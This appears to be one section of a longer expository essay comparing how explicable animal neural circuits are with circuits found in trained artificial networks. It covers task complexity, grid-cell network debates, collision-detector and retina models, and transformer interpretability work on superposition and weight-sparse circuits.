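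The experimenter also has to separate the stimulus from the animal's response to it. When a fly turns, the scene slides across its eyes, which affects how it turns next. Reichardt's group broke this loop by gluing a cardboard triangle to a housefly's back and attaching it to an instrument that held the fly still and measured how hard it tried to turn. The group could use the measurement to move the surrounding pattern as if the fly were turning, or ignore it and move the pattern as they liked. Heiligenberg's group gained the same control over the stimulus by replacing the fish's discharge with an artificial one.

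A sweep is complete only for the variables that the researcher thought to include. Experiments with one artificial neighbour could not have uncovered the electric fish's response to social envelopes, which require at least two neighbours.

### How a simple task limits the data

When neuroscientists record from hundreds of neurons during a simple task and average over many repetitions, the activity is usually much simpler than the number of neurons would suggest. If two neurons always rise and fall together, one number describes both. The dimensionality of a recording is roughly how many such numbers it takes to reproduce most of the variation in the neurons.

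Drifting gratings show how a stimulus can keep this number low. A cell that only adds up its inputs responds to a steadily drifting grating with a sine wave of the same frequency. Measured from its average, its activity is

a cos ωt + b sin ωt

where only *a* and *b* differ from cell to cell. Two numbers that change over time, cos ωt and sin ωt, therefore describe every such cell, whether the researcher records ten or ten thousand.

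Gao and Ganguli (2015) generalise this point in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* with a quantity they call neuronal task complexity. It measures how many different patterns of activity a task could produce, given the range of each task variable and how far the variable has to change before the activity changes much. They prove that the dimensionality of the averaged activity cannot exceed the neuronal task complexity.

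Gao and Ganguli's example is a monkey reaching in different directions, where the variables are the direction and the time since the reach began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activity stays similar over about 90° of direction and 100 milliseconds of time, and that a reach lasts 600 milliseconds. A full circle contains four such steps and the reach contains six, so in this simplified calculation the task complexity is 4 × 6 = 24. Recordings from 100 neurons and from 10,000 would both have at most about 24 dimensions, so a researcher has to make the task more complex to get richer data. Gao and Ganguli report that recordings from the motor areas of monkeys reaching in eight directions support this explanation.

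They also calculate that, for a given number of task variables, the number of neurons a researcher needs to record to get an accurate picture of the activity grows with the logarithm of the task complexity. If the reaches in the example lasted three times as long, the complexity would rise from 24 to 72, but the number of neurons needed would rise by only about 35%.

This is encouraging for anyone who can record only a small fraction of a brain, but it applies poorly to the circuits in flies. The calculation assumes that activity is spread more or less at random across the neurons, so any sample will do. In the fly's optic lobe each cell type has its own function, and a small random sample could easily miss Mi9, which is needed to explain how T4 multiplies. The limit on dimensionality also makes a simple-looking recording hard to interpret, because the circuit may be simple or the experiment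 may have tested very little of what it can do.

### What simple stimuli miss

Physiologists had a good reason to use gratings. Any image is a sum of gratings, so if a cell only adds its inputs, its responses to gratings predict its response to everything else. Hassenstein and Reichardt's motion detector multiplies its inputs, but its average response to a moving pattern of stripes is still the sum of its average responses to the gratings that make up the pattern, because the product of two sine waves with different frequencies averages to zero. This may be one reason gratings were so informative in flies.

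Division breaks the rule. It matters in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In the standard model, a V1 cell computes a weighted sum of the light in its receptive field, and the activity of neighbouring cells then scales the result down. As a simple version, let the response be

D / (1 + D + S)

where *D* is the drive from the cell's receptive field and *S* is the activity that the surroundings cause in its neighbours. With *D* = 1 and nothing in the surroundings, the response is 0.5. If the surroundings bring *S* to 3, it falls to 0.2. But if *D* is zero, the response is zero whatever the surroundings contain, so a researcher who tests them with isolated spots will find no effect.

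In 2004 Olshausen and David Field estimated how much of V1 neuroscientists had explained. They reckoned that electrodes miss 5–10% of cells because their spikes are too small, another 5–10% because they don't respond visibly to the test images, and 50–60% because they seldom fire. Allowing for overlap, they put the share of adequately sampled cells at 40%. Models of those cells accounted for 30–40% of the variation in their responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the two shares gave 12–16%, leaving about 85% of V1's function unexplained.

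The figure is a rough guess. Silent cells make up the largest share of the missing cells, and estimating their number required assuming a distribution of firing rates. The calculation also counts every unrecorded cell as wholly unexplained, although some may behave just like the recorded ones.

The evidence that models did badly on natural scenes is more direct. Olshausen and his colleagues mapped the receptive fields of V1 cells in anaesthetised cats, then used the maps to predict the cells' responses to film clips. For most cells, the correlation between prediction and response was well below 0.5, so the model explained less than a quarter of the variation. The researchers had left out the effect of neighbouring cells, so a fuller version of the standard model might have done better. *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function* (2013) describes a later test with natural movies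 on cells from all layers of V1, in which some layers were easier to model than others.

Experiments with natural scenes also changed the account of how the surrounding image affects a V1 cell's response. In an earlier experiment, surrounding a short line with a texture of other lines reduced V1 cells' responses by 34% on average, which suggested that the surroundings mainly suppress responses. Vinje and Gallant (2002), whose results Olshausen discusses, used films that imitated what an eye sees as it jumps around a natural scene. They measured, in bits, how much a cell's response narrowed down what the animal was seeing.

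When the film covered only the receptive field of one cell, the cell transmitted 13.1 bits per second, or 0.18 bits per spike. When the film was four times as wide, the cell transmitted 28.4 bits per second, or 0.67 bits per spike. Its firing rate therefore fell from about 73 spikes per second to 42, while the information it transmitted per second more than doubled. The surrounding part of the film strongly suppressed the cell's responses to some images and strengthened its responses to others, which made it more selective. Across the whole sample, the wider film raised the information per spike by 85% on average.

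Experimenters also control less of a cell's input in V1 than in the small circuits. Olshausen cites estimates that less than 5% of the excitatory input to V1's main receiving layer comes from the relay that carries signals from the eyes, and that this input accounts for less than 35% of a cell's response. Most of the remaining input comes from other cortical cells, which the experimenter can control only indirectly through the picture. By contrast, a T4 cell's main inputs all follow the light closely, so an experimenter who controls the light largely controls the cell.

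### Behaviour outside the laboratory

Simple experiments have also given too narrow a view of what flies and fish do. Reichardt's group tested female houseflies because they fly more reliably than males, but it is the males that chase other flies to mate. A tethered fly also gets no normal signals from its halteres, small organs that sense rotation. Drawing on this research, Marr wrote that about five rigid, independent systems control the fly's flight. Wagner and colleagues report that neuroethologists, who study the neural basis of natural behaviour, objected to reducing the animal to so few systems. When Michael Land and Thomas Collett studied flies in free flight in the 1970s, they found a much wider range of behaviour, especially in a hoverfly that shadows and circles other flies.

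Similarly, *The decoding of electrosensory systems* (2006) describes how researchers returned to the jamming avoidance circuit of electric fish to study how the fish capture prey and signal to one another. This led them to reconsider what the circuit's solutions are for.

In both animals, later work mostly changed the explanation of what the circuit does for the animal, but not of how cells detect motion or compare the timing of two signals. The V1 results are more damaging because the cells' responses themselves differed from what the simple experiments predicted.

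### Were these circuits just easy?

The six systems may be famous because they were easy to explain. Researchers had many animals to choose from. Wagner and colleagues counted more than 1,500 kinds in almost 10,000 papers that one journal of comparative physiology published over a century, and 58% of them appeared in only one paper each. Most of the papers weren't attempts to explain a circuit, so we can't use them to calculate a success rate. But if physiologists try many animals and textbooks keep the best results, we can infer little about the typical circuit from the textbook cases.

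Krogh's principle adds its own bias, because the feature that makes an animal convenient to study may also make it unusual. Green and colleagues give the example of the ball python, whose intestine shrinks to a third of its size between meals and regrows quickly after one. Researchers hoped this fast regrowth would teach them how to help people whose intestines have stopped working properly after starvation or long intravenous feeding. But a human intestine has to grow new cells, while the python's recovers quickly because it keeps its cells and inflates them with droplets of fat, a mechanism that seems to be unique to snakes.

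The same objection applies to the barn owl. It compares timing between its ears at 5 to 10 kHz, higher than mammals typically can, and its delay lines were a poor guide to how small mammals locate sounds. But findings from special cases can generalise, as they did from Krogh's tortoise and from *Eigenmannia*, whose rules *Gymnarchus* shares.

Green and colleagues answer that Krogh never meant researchers to stop at one animal, since he thought general claims required comparison across many species. They treat how widely a finding applies as something to test. In practice, few species get tested. Clark, Hutchinson and Garland, in *The Anti-Krogh principle*, warn that strict use of Krogh's rule would leave the vast majority of species unstudied. Current habits also narrow the range. Rats and mice made up about 18% of the mammals used in physiological research in Krogh's day and about 90% in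 2009. Researchers increasingly pick animals for their genetic tools, and *NSF Workshop Report* (2025) notes that such tools exist for only a few species.

Calling these problems "easy" is also partly hindsight. In the mid-1980s Masakazu Konishi, who led the owl research, told his junior colleagues that "The gold is off the owl". Researchers had by then found the owl's map of space but didn't yet know how its brain computes the map. The work on delay lines and multiplication came later.

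The best defence of the easy cases is that they show what an explanation looks like, though they don't make it more likely that a randomly chosen circuit will have one as simple. Gao and Ganguli borrow a standard from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that we understand a theory when we can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Hassenstein and Reichardt's detector meets this standard, since we can see from its formula that it responds most when ωτ = 1, whatever the width of the stripes. So does the model of the locust's LGMD, with its constant threshold angle. In Olshausen's film experiment, by contrast, even running the model didn't predict how most of the cells would respond.

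## Do networks trained on the same tasks arrive at the same circuits?

Engineers can train a network of simple units to track a heading, as a fly does, by adjusting its connections until its errors are small. If such task-optimised networks kept arriving at the fly's circuit, the task would explain much of that circuit, and researchers might be able to predict circuits that nobody has found. If training led to several different circuits, the task alone couldn't explain why the fly has its particular circuit.

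The meaning of a resemblance between a trained network and an animal's circuit depends on how much biology was built into the network. A generic network starts with random connections, so a match suggests that the task favours the animal's solution. An anatomical network starts with part of the animal's wiring, so a match counts only in features that training could change. A fitted network is trained to reproduce recordings of real neurons. Its output resembles the animal's by design, so the test is whether its hidden units resemble cells that were not used in the fitting.

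### A generic network that tracks its heading

Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, trained a network of 100 units, each of which could connect to every other. The units follow an equation much like the one for the ring attractor in the fly's compass:

τ · dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j W_ij · r_j + input + b_i + noise, where r_i = max(0, tanh x_i)

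Theorists chose connection strengths that follow a cosine for the ring attractor, whereas training set all 9,900 strengths W_ij in this network. The network received its starting heading and its turning speed, and was trained to output the sine and cosine of its current heading for 500 steps of 25 milliseconds each. Training reduced the squared error and penalised high activity.

After training, 12 of the network's 100 units were silent, and most of the other 88 resembled cells in the fly's compass. The compass units, as Cueva and colleagues called them, responded to heading but hardly at all to turning. The shifters responded to heading and also to turning in one direction. The network had no pronounced tuning of this kind before training. Compass units excited others with similar preferred headings and inhibited those with opposite ones. Shifters excited compass units with preferred headings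 a little further round the circle in their own turning direction, much as the fly's P-EN neurons do.

When Cueva and colleagues cut the connections from the compass units, the bump of activity disappeared, and it formed again when they restored the connections. When they cut the connections from the clockwise shifters while the heading was constant, the bump drifted anticlockwise. The two sets of shifters therefore push the bump in opposite directions even then, as the fly's two sets of P-EN neurons seem to do.

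The network also differs from the fly's circuit. Its compass units still held the bump when both sets of shifters were disconnected, but silencing P-EN2 neurons in a fly almost abolishes the bump in the dark. The network's shifters also connect to many compass units, while the fly's connections are much narrower.

Part of the match follows from how the researchers set the task. The network's two outputs are weighted sums of its units' activity and have to equal the sine and cosine of the heading, so the activity must trace a closed loop as the heading goes full circle. Any network that succeeds will have this ring of states, so the ring is weak evidence. The separate shifters and their offset connections are better evidence, because this argument doesn't require them.

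The detailed results come from one trained network for each range of turning speeds, so they don't show how often training would produce a different circuit. Cueva and colleagues also sorted the units into types after training, and they describe their comparisons with animals as largely qualitative. They did find that networks trained on slow turns developed more compass units, while networks trained on fast turns developed more shifters.

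### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex of the mammalian brain, fire when the animal reaches any of a set of points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Theorists have long thought that these cells help with path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements. Several groups trained networks to work out their own position and found units with grid-like patterns. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported one such result. This work suggested that the task might explain why the cells fire in a grid.

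In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how dependable this result was. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the type of network, the training method and the form in which the network reported its position. Most networks learned to estimate their position to within 10 cm, but few developed anything like grid cells.

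They used a lenient criterion, counting a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit passed a threshold on the score from earlier papers. That score also rates some patterns highly that don't repeat. They concentrated their search on settings that had produced grids before. Both choices favoured the claim they were criticising. The failure rate still depends on which settings they tried, so it isn't the probability that path integration produces grid cells in general.

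Whether the networks developed grids depended on how their outputs represented position. Grids didn't develop when the outputs were coordinates, or when each output unit responded to one place with a simple bump of activity. They did develop when each output unit had an excitatory bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition, but only for a particular version of that shape.

A simplified calculation suggests why. According to a 2019 theory by Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues, a trained network builds its map from the waves that are strongest in its output units' tuning. Suppose the excitatory bump has width σ and the inhibitory bump is twice as wide. For a wave of length *L*, let u = 2π²σ²/L². The wider bump covers four times the area, which gives the factors of 4 below.

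| Tuning of the output units | Strength of a wave | Strongest wave |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory bump only | e^(−u) | Infinitely long, so no lattice |
| Two bumps of equal height | e^(−u) − 4e^(−4u) | Infinitely long, so no lattice |
| Two bumps of equal total | e^(−u) − e^(−4u) | About 6.5σ long, so a lattice is possible |

In the second row, the infinitely long wave has a strength of −3, about ten times the largest magnitude at any other wavelength. In the third row, the two bumps cancel for that wave and leave a band of shorter waves. Three such waves at 60° to one another make a triangular lattice. The favoured wavelength depends only on σ, which the programmer chooses.

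The trained networks behaved in much the same way. The spacing of their grids grew with the width of the output units' tuning, and almost every network developed grids of a single spacing, whereas real animals have several groups of grid cells, with spacings that differ by a factor of about 1.4 from one group to the next. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that place cells, which the output units are supposed to represent, don't have the inhibitory surround.

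Defenders of the trained networks can answer that if a theory specifies when grids should appear, networks outside those conditions don't refute it. *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, a reply, addresses this issue. But Schaeffer and colleagues had also trained 1,086 networks with settings for which the theory predicts lattices. Only one produced higher grid scores than the networks with the favoured output tuning, and two others that differed from it only in their random starting values did not. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the theory describes how to fit a fixed pattern and applies poorly to networks that have to learn path integration.

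In a follow-up, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues repeated that grid-like tuning almost never appears unless researchers insert it by means unrelated to path integration. How much the networks explain depends on whether the tuning chosen as a target for their output units is part of the task. Getting grids from that target would help to explain grid cells if experiments showed that the brain has the same target for its position signal, but if researchers choose it because it gives grids, the match mostly reflects their choice. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Ila Fiete said that relaxing any of the requirements on the output units strongly reduces a network's ability to produce grid cells, although it usually still solves the task.

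Other researchers have looked for requirements that produce grids more reliably. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) adds a constraint that makes a network's activity change in proportion to the distance travelled. In the same year, Fiete's group reported that a different training objective could produce several groups of grid cells with different spacings. These results suggest that grids come from path integration plus some other requirement, which is a weaker claim than the original one. The question was still open in 2025, when *The Principle of Isomorphism*, a theory of grid cells' activity, and *Vector Quantization in the Brain*, which applies grid-like codes to networks that model their surroundings, cited papers from both sides.

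Anatomy can justify a design choice. Lindsey, Ganguli and Deny (2018), in *Identifying the constraints and redundancies shaping the retinal code*, trained networks to classify objects in photographs. When the early layers had many more units than the image had pixels, the units responded to edges of particular orientations, as many cells in the visual cortex do. When the researchers severely limited the number of units, the units developed round receptive fields with an opposing surround, as in the retina. The optic nerve has room for only a limited number of fibres, so the researchers had a reason for the limit besides the retina-like receptive fields it produced.

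### Collision detectors with two solutions

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions*, built some of the fly's anatomy into their networks and counted the results of many training runs. They modelled LPLC2 neurons, which help trigger a fly's escape jump. Each cell has four branches, one in each layer of the lobula plate. Each branch extends in the direction of motion that its layer prefers, so the cell is suited to detecting edges that spread outwards from a centre.

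In the model, each unit views a cone of space 60° wide through Hassenstein and Reichardt's motion detectors, spaced 5° apart. Its response and the network's estimate of the chance of a collision are

r_m = max(0, Σ_d W_d · U_d + b) and P = average over time of S(Σ_m r_m + c)

Here U_d is the map of motion in direction *d* (up, down, left or right), W_d is a map of positive and negative weights, and *S* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues required the four weight maps to be rotated copies of one another, with mirror symmetry, which left only 58 numbers to train. They didn't specify where excitation and inhibition should go.

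The training set contained 4,000 simulated movements. A quarter were objects on a collision course, and the rest were near misses, retreating objects and rotations of the whole scene. For each number of units, the researchers trained the model from 200 random starting points. Between 5% and 15% of the runs got stuck with weights close to zero, and the others reached one of two opposite solutions.

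| | Outward solution | Inward solution |
|---|---|---|
| What excites a unit | Edges moving away from the centre of its view | Edges moving towards the centre |
| Collisions it detects | Objects within about 30° of the direction it faces | Objects from about 30° to 90° off that direction |
| Activity during an approach | A few units respond strongly | Many units respond more weakly |
| What it rejects better | Near misses and retreating objects | Rotation of the scene |
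| Resembles LPLC2 | Yes | No |

The inward solution works because of geometry. If objects can come from any direction, only about 7% arrive within 30° of the direction a unit faces, while 43% arrive between 30° and 90° from it. A single inward unit therefore detects collisions better than a single outward one. With more than 32 units, the population covers the whole field of view and both solutions detect collisions almost perfectly.

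The ratio of outward to inward solutions stayed around 0.5 regardless of the number of units, so at least half of the runs that learned the task gave the inward solution, which differs from the fly's. But the proportion depended on small details of the model. When the researchers passed each inhibitory signal through its own threshold, almost 90% of runs with 256 units gave the outward solution. With a smoother response function and fewer than 32 units, every successful run gave the inward one. Adding a rotating background to the training set made the outward solution more accurate than the inward one.

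Zhou and colleagues compared the outward solution with earlier recordings from LPLC2 that they hadn't used in training. A network with 256 units reproduced the cell's responses to expanding discs and bars, and its suppression by motion at the edge of its view. The network's activity, like that of the locust's LGMD, peaked at a time before collision that depended linearly on the object's size divided by its speed. The version with thresholds on its inhibition found the fly's layout most often, but it was less dependable in reproducing the cell's responses. Some of its outward solutions failed these tests, for example by responding strongly to moving gratings.

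These networks show that an LPLC2-like cell is one good solution, but they don't explain why flies evolved it instead of the inward one. Training the network with measured fly wiring also gives more than one solution, and in some trained copies the preferred direction of a T4 subtype is reversed.

### Networks fitted to the retina

Researchers can record from ganglion cells by laying electrodes against the retina, but the cells that supply them are harder to reach. Fitted networks can be used to infer what these hidden cells do. *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution* recovered components consistent with the known anatomy of bipolar cells. In *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018) used 40 minutes of ganglion cell responses to random flicker. Their layered model predicted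 spikes 53% better than a standard single-stage model, and its hidden units also had properties like those of bipolar cells.

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, fitted a three-layer network to the responses of salamander ganglion cells to 50 minutes of jittering photographs. Each of the first two layers contained eight types of unit, repeated across the image. The network predicted responses to new images almost as well as the variability of the real cells allows.

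To test the hidden units, the researchers compared them with 43 bipolar and amacrine cells recorded in other retinas, taking the best match for each cell among the network's 16 types. Because picking the best of 16 would make even a poor model look better, they also measured the best matches between one recorded cell and another. The model units matched the recorded cells about as closely as the recorded cells matched each other. Networks that started from different random values gave similar matches. However, the researchers had collected the recordings for other studies, and the cells were mostly of the OFF type, so they don't represent the whole retina.

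The network also reproduced effects that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli. One is the omitted stimulus response. If a light flashes regularly and then skips a flash, a ganglion cell fires a large burst at about the time it would have responded to the missing flash. Networks showed this effect when fitted to photographs but not when fitted to random flicker. Another effect, sensitivity to an object moving against its background, appeared only in networks trained on films of swimming fish.

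### Reducing a network to a circuit

A network that predicts the retina's output can be as hard to understand as the retina. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, started from an earlier version of this model and worked out which hidden units cause each response. If *F* is the network's output and z_c the input to hidden unit *c*, that unit's contribution is

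A_c = z_c · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂z_c) dα

The integral averages the output's sensitivity to the unit as the stimulus grows from nothing (α = 0) to full strength (α = 1). The contributions always add up to the response. Suppose F = max(0, z₁ − z₂ − 1), with z₁ = 4 and z₂ = 1, so the response is 2. The output stays at zero until α reaches ⅓, so the average sensitivity is ⅔ for the first unit and −⅔ for the second. Multiplying these by z₁ and z₂ gives contributions of about 2.67 and −0.67, which add up to 2.

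The first layer has 10,368 units, but a flash lights the whole retina evenly, so Tanaka and colleagues could combine all the units of each type and consider only eight contributions. They kept the types with the largest contributions and tested whether a network with only those types still produced the effect.

Three types were enough to produce the omitted stimulus response. One OFF type produced the small responses to the regular flashes, and two ON types produced the final burst. One ON type responds early but has a long memory, so it adds up several flashes and contributes more when they come quickly. The other responds later and depends only on the last flash. Faster flashes increase the early contribution, so the burst comes sooner. Earlier models had not explained how the peak of the burst shifts with the flash rate.

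The reduced circuits differ between papers. Maheswaranathan and colleagues attribute the omitted stimulus response to at least two OFF types and one ON type. The difference may be partly in the labels, because Tanaka and colleagues named the types by their net effect on the ganglion cell. The explanation of latency coding, in which stronger flashes cause earlier responses, changed more clearly. The 2019 explanation was that a slower ON signal cuts short a fast OFF signal. The 2023 explanation is a difference in timing between excitation and inhibition within both the ON and OFF pathways, which agrees better with experiments that blocked the ON pathway with drugs. Tanaka and colleagues left for future work the question of whether networks with other starting values or designs reduce to the same circuits.

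### Has a trained network predicted a circuit that was later found?

None of the networks described here has clearly made a new prediction about a circuit that experiments later confirmed. In the closest case, Cueva's network developed excitatory connections between compass units with similar preferred headings, and a year later electron microscope images confirmed such connections between the fly's E-PG neurons. But hand-built models had already assumed them, and Cueva and colleagues presented them as agreement with earlier work, not as a new prediction.

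They did make two new predictions: that the clockwise and anticlockwise shifters connect to each other in a specific pattern, and that shifters inhibit compass units on the trailing side of the bump as well as exciting those on the leading side. An artificial unit can excite some units and inhibit others, but P-EN neurons excite E-PG neurons, so any inhibition on the trailing side would probably have to come through another cell type.

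The retina models have been more useful for predicting what cells respond to than for identifying the circuits involved. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* describes a search for the coloured, moving stimuli that best excite each type of mouse ganglion cell, and leaves identifying the underlying circuits to targeted experiments.

The account of the omitted stimulus response is the most specific circuit proposal, and its 2019 version could be tested by silencing the bipolar cells with the long memory. If that version is right, a burst should remain but come at the same delay whatever the flash rate. Physiologists would first have to identify those cells in a salamander's retina and find a way to silence them without affecting the other ON cells.

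## Do trained networks share the features that made these circuits explicable?

The animal circuits were easier to explain because their parts recur from one animal to the next, many parts have one main role, and each cell connects to only a small fraction of the others. The tasks were also narrow, experimenters could control the input, and someone usually had a candidate algorithm. Researchers studying trained artificial networks begin with fewer of these advantages but have much better access. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that these researchers can measure and alter any part exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly. Physiologists had to puff transmitter onto a dendrite in a living fly to learn what one glutamate channel does in a T4 cell, whereas the equivalent experiment on an artificial network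 is to set some numbers to zero and run the network again.

This access hasn't been enough to understand trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call neural networks an example of the pitfalls of reductionism, because researchers understand each part but not the system. Jonas and Kording had the same problem with their microprocessor.

Much of the recent work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Between the attention layers are layers of units, usually called neurons, that process each token separately.

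### Do the parts recur?

Copies of a trained network are identical, so an experimenter can pool results from them without the differences found between individual flies. Individual differences do arise when researchers train the same kind of network twice.

Training doesn't give a unit a fixed identity. If units 3 and 7 in a hidden layer swap places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. A layer of 100 units has 100! such arrangements, or about 10¹⁵⁸. When a layer only adds up its inputs, there is even more freedom. Its incoming weights W₁ and outgoing weights W₂ affect the output only through their product, and

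W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)

for any invertible matrix *R*. Two networks can therefore behave identically although no unit in one resembles any unit in the other. Researchers have to match units by what they respond to, since position means nothing and there are no genes or cell shapes to help.

One of the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability, according to He and colleagues, is that features and circuits are universal across models. The small networks in the previous section give this assumption mixed support. Networks fitted to the salamander's retina matched its cells about equally well whatever their starting values, but the collision detectors reached two opposite solutions. Animal anatomy or recordings constrained these models, which should have made similar solutions more likely. A circuit from a single training run may therefore be only one of several that training could have produced.

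Transformers resemble the fly's eye in one way. They apply the same weights to every token, much as the eye repeats the same cell types in every column, so a circuit that works at one position in a text is available at all the others.

### Units with several roles

A single neuron in an ordinary language model often responds to things that have nothing obvious in common. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using each neuron to help represent several of them.

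A network with two units can represent three features, such as cats, cars and trees, by giving each its own pair of activities: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for trees. Drawn as arrows on a graph, the pairs are 120° apart. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the two products and sets any negative total to zero.

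| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Tree reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A tree | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A cat and a car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when the features appear one at a time. When two appear together, each registers at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. If each feature appears independently in 5% of pictures, two or more appear together in fewer than 1% of them, so the network gains a third feature with few errors.

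The network is hard to understand one unit at a time. Unit 1 changes its activity for all three features, so it has no simple label. Silencing it eliminates the cat reading and weakens the other two by a quarter. A researcher who knew the three arrows could describe the network easily, but a list of units doesn't show them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them.

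The usual tool for finding such arrows is the sparse autoencoder, an extra network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that using it commits a researcher to the theory that features are seldom active and that their contributions add up. Both assumptions hold in the example of cats, cars and trees. If they were false for some part of a real network, the autoencoder would still produce a list of features.

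Animal neurons, such as the electric fish's midbrain cells, can also have several roles, but researchers could still explain the fish's jamming avoidance response because they knew which signals to look for.

### What happens when the wiring is sparse

A unit in an ordinary network typically connects to every unit in the next layer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers with almost all the connections missing. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron that can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream is less able to spread a concept across many of them.

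They trained the models on Python code and then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A node in the circuit is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They froze every node outside the circuit at its average activity. They accepted a circuit when its loss, a measure of error, fell to 0.15, which means it typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

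At any given accuracy, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Performance fell sharply when the circuit was frozen and the rest of the network kept running, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

Gao and colleagues then worked out by hand how three circuits operate, spending about a day on each. One decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark:

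1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there to the end of the text.
3. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark the model writes.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in the network, including those 9, so most of their connections serve something else, but a person could still inspect all 41.

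Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. The average falls as the list gets longer, so the circuit should treat some long nested lists as flat. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which is above it, but two among 20 tokens give 0.1, the same as one among 10. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model makes this mistake on long lists. They could also cause errors by putting a stray bracket earlier in the text. Predicting a previously unknown error is better evidence for an explanation of a circuit than showing that damaging the circuit does harm.

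Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits partly because they looked simple, and they describe all 20 tasks as simple. Making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights were more accurate and easier to interpret, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that sparse models will never match the most capable models, because sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run.

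Krogh advised biologists to choose an animal that is convenient to study, and Gao and colleagues in effect made a convenient network by training sparse models. To connect such models to ordinary networks, they trained one alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each into that of the other. They describe the results as preliminary.

### Does the circuit belong to the network?

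A circuit can do a task without being what the network uses to do it. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the main result. On two of three language tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one, and on the third only some of them did. The circuits also looked easy to understand, but when tested, they often did not match what the whole network was doing.

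One test applied the pruning method to a nonsense rule, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, while the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. The smaller circuit for the real task is somewhat reassuring, but there was no reason for the network to contain a circuit for the nonsense rule at all.

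For example, suppose that six nodes push the model towards a certain word by 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3, so their effects cancel. If the pruning method keeps only the first three, the resulting circuit pushes strongly towards that word. The method searches for a combination of nodes that gives the right answer, and a large network has many combinations.

In another test, sentences mentioned two people, and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. During pruning, the two people were always opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both people were the same sex, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut. The replication ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the required accuracy. Many of the resulting circuits failed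 almost completely on same-sex pairs.

The replication froze deleted nodes at zero because this gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Its author thinks that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but that these would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. He also says the results are evidence against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights. One reader proposed testing the circuits more strictly by switching some deleted nodes back on, chosen either at random or to make the circuit fail, and seeing whether it still works. In the six-node example, restoring the node that contributes −3 would halve the output and expose the problem.

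Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the standard that the circuits failed. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity at each layer. Groschner and colleagues checked a T4 cell's intermediate steps in a similar way by measuring its resistance as well as its voltage.

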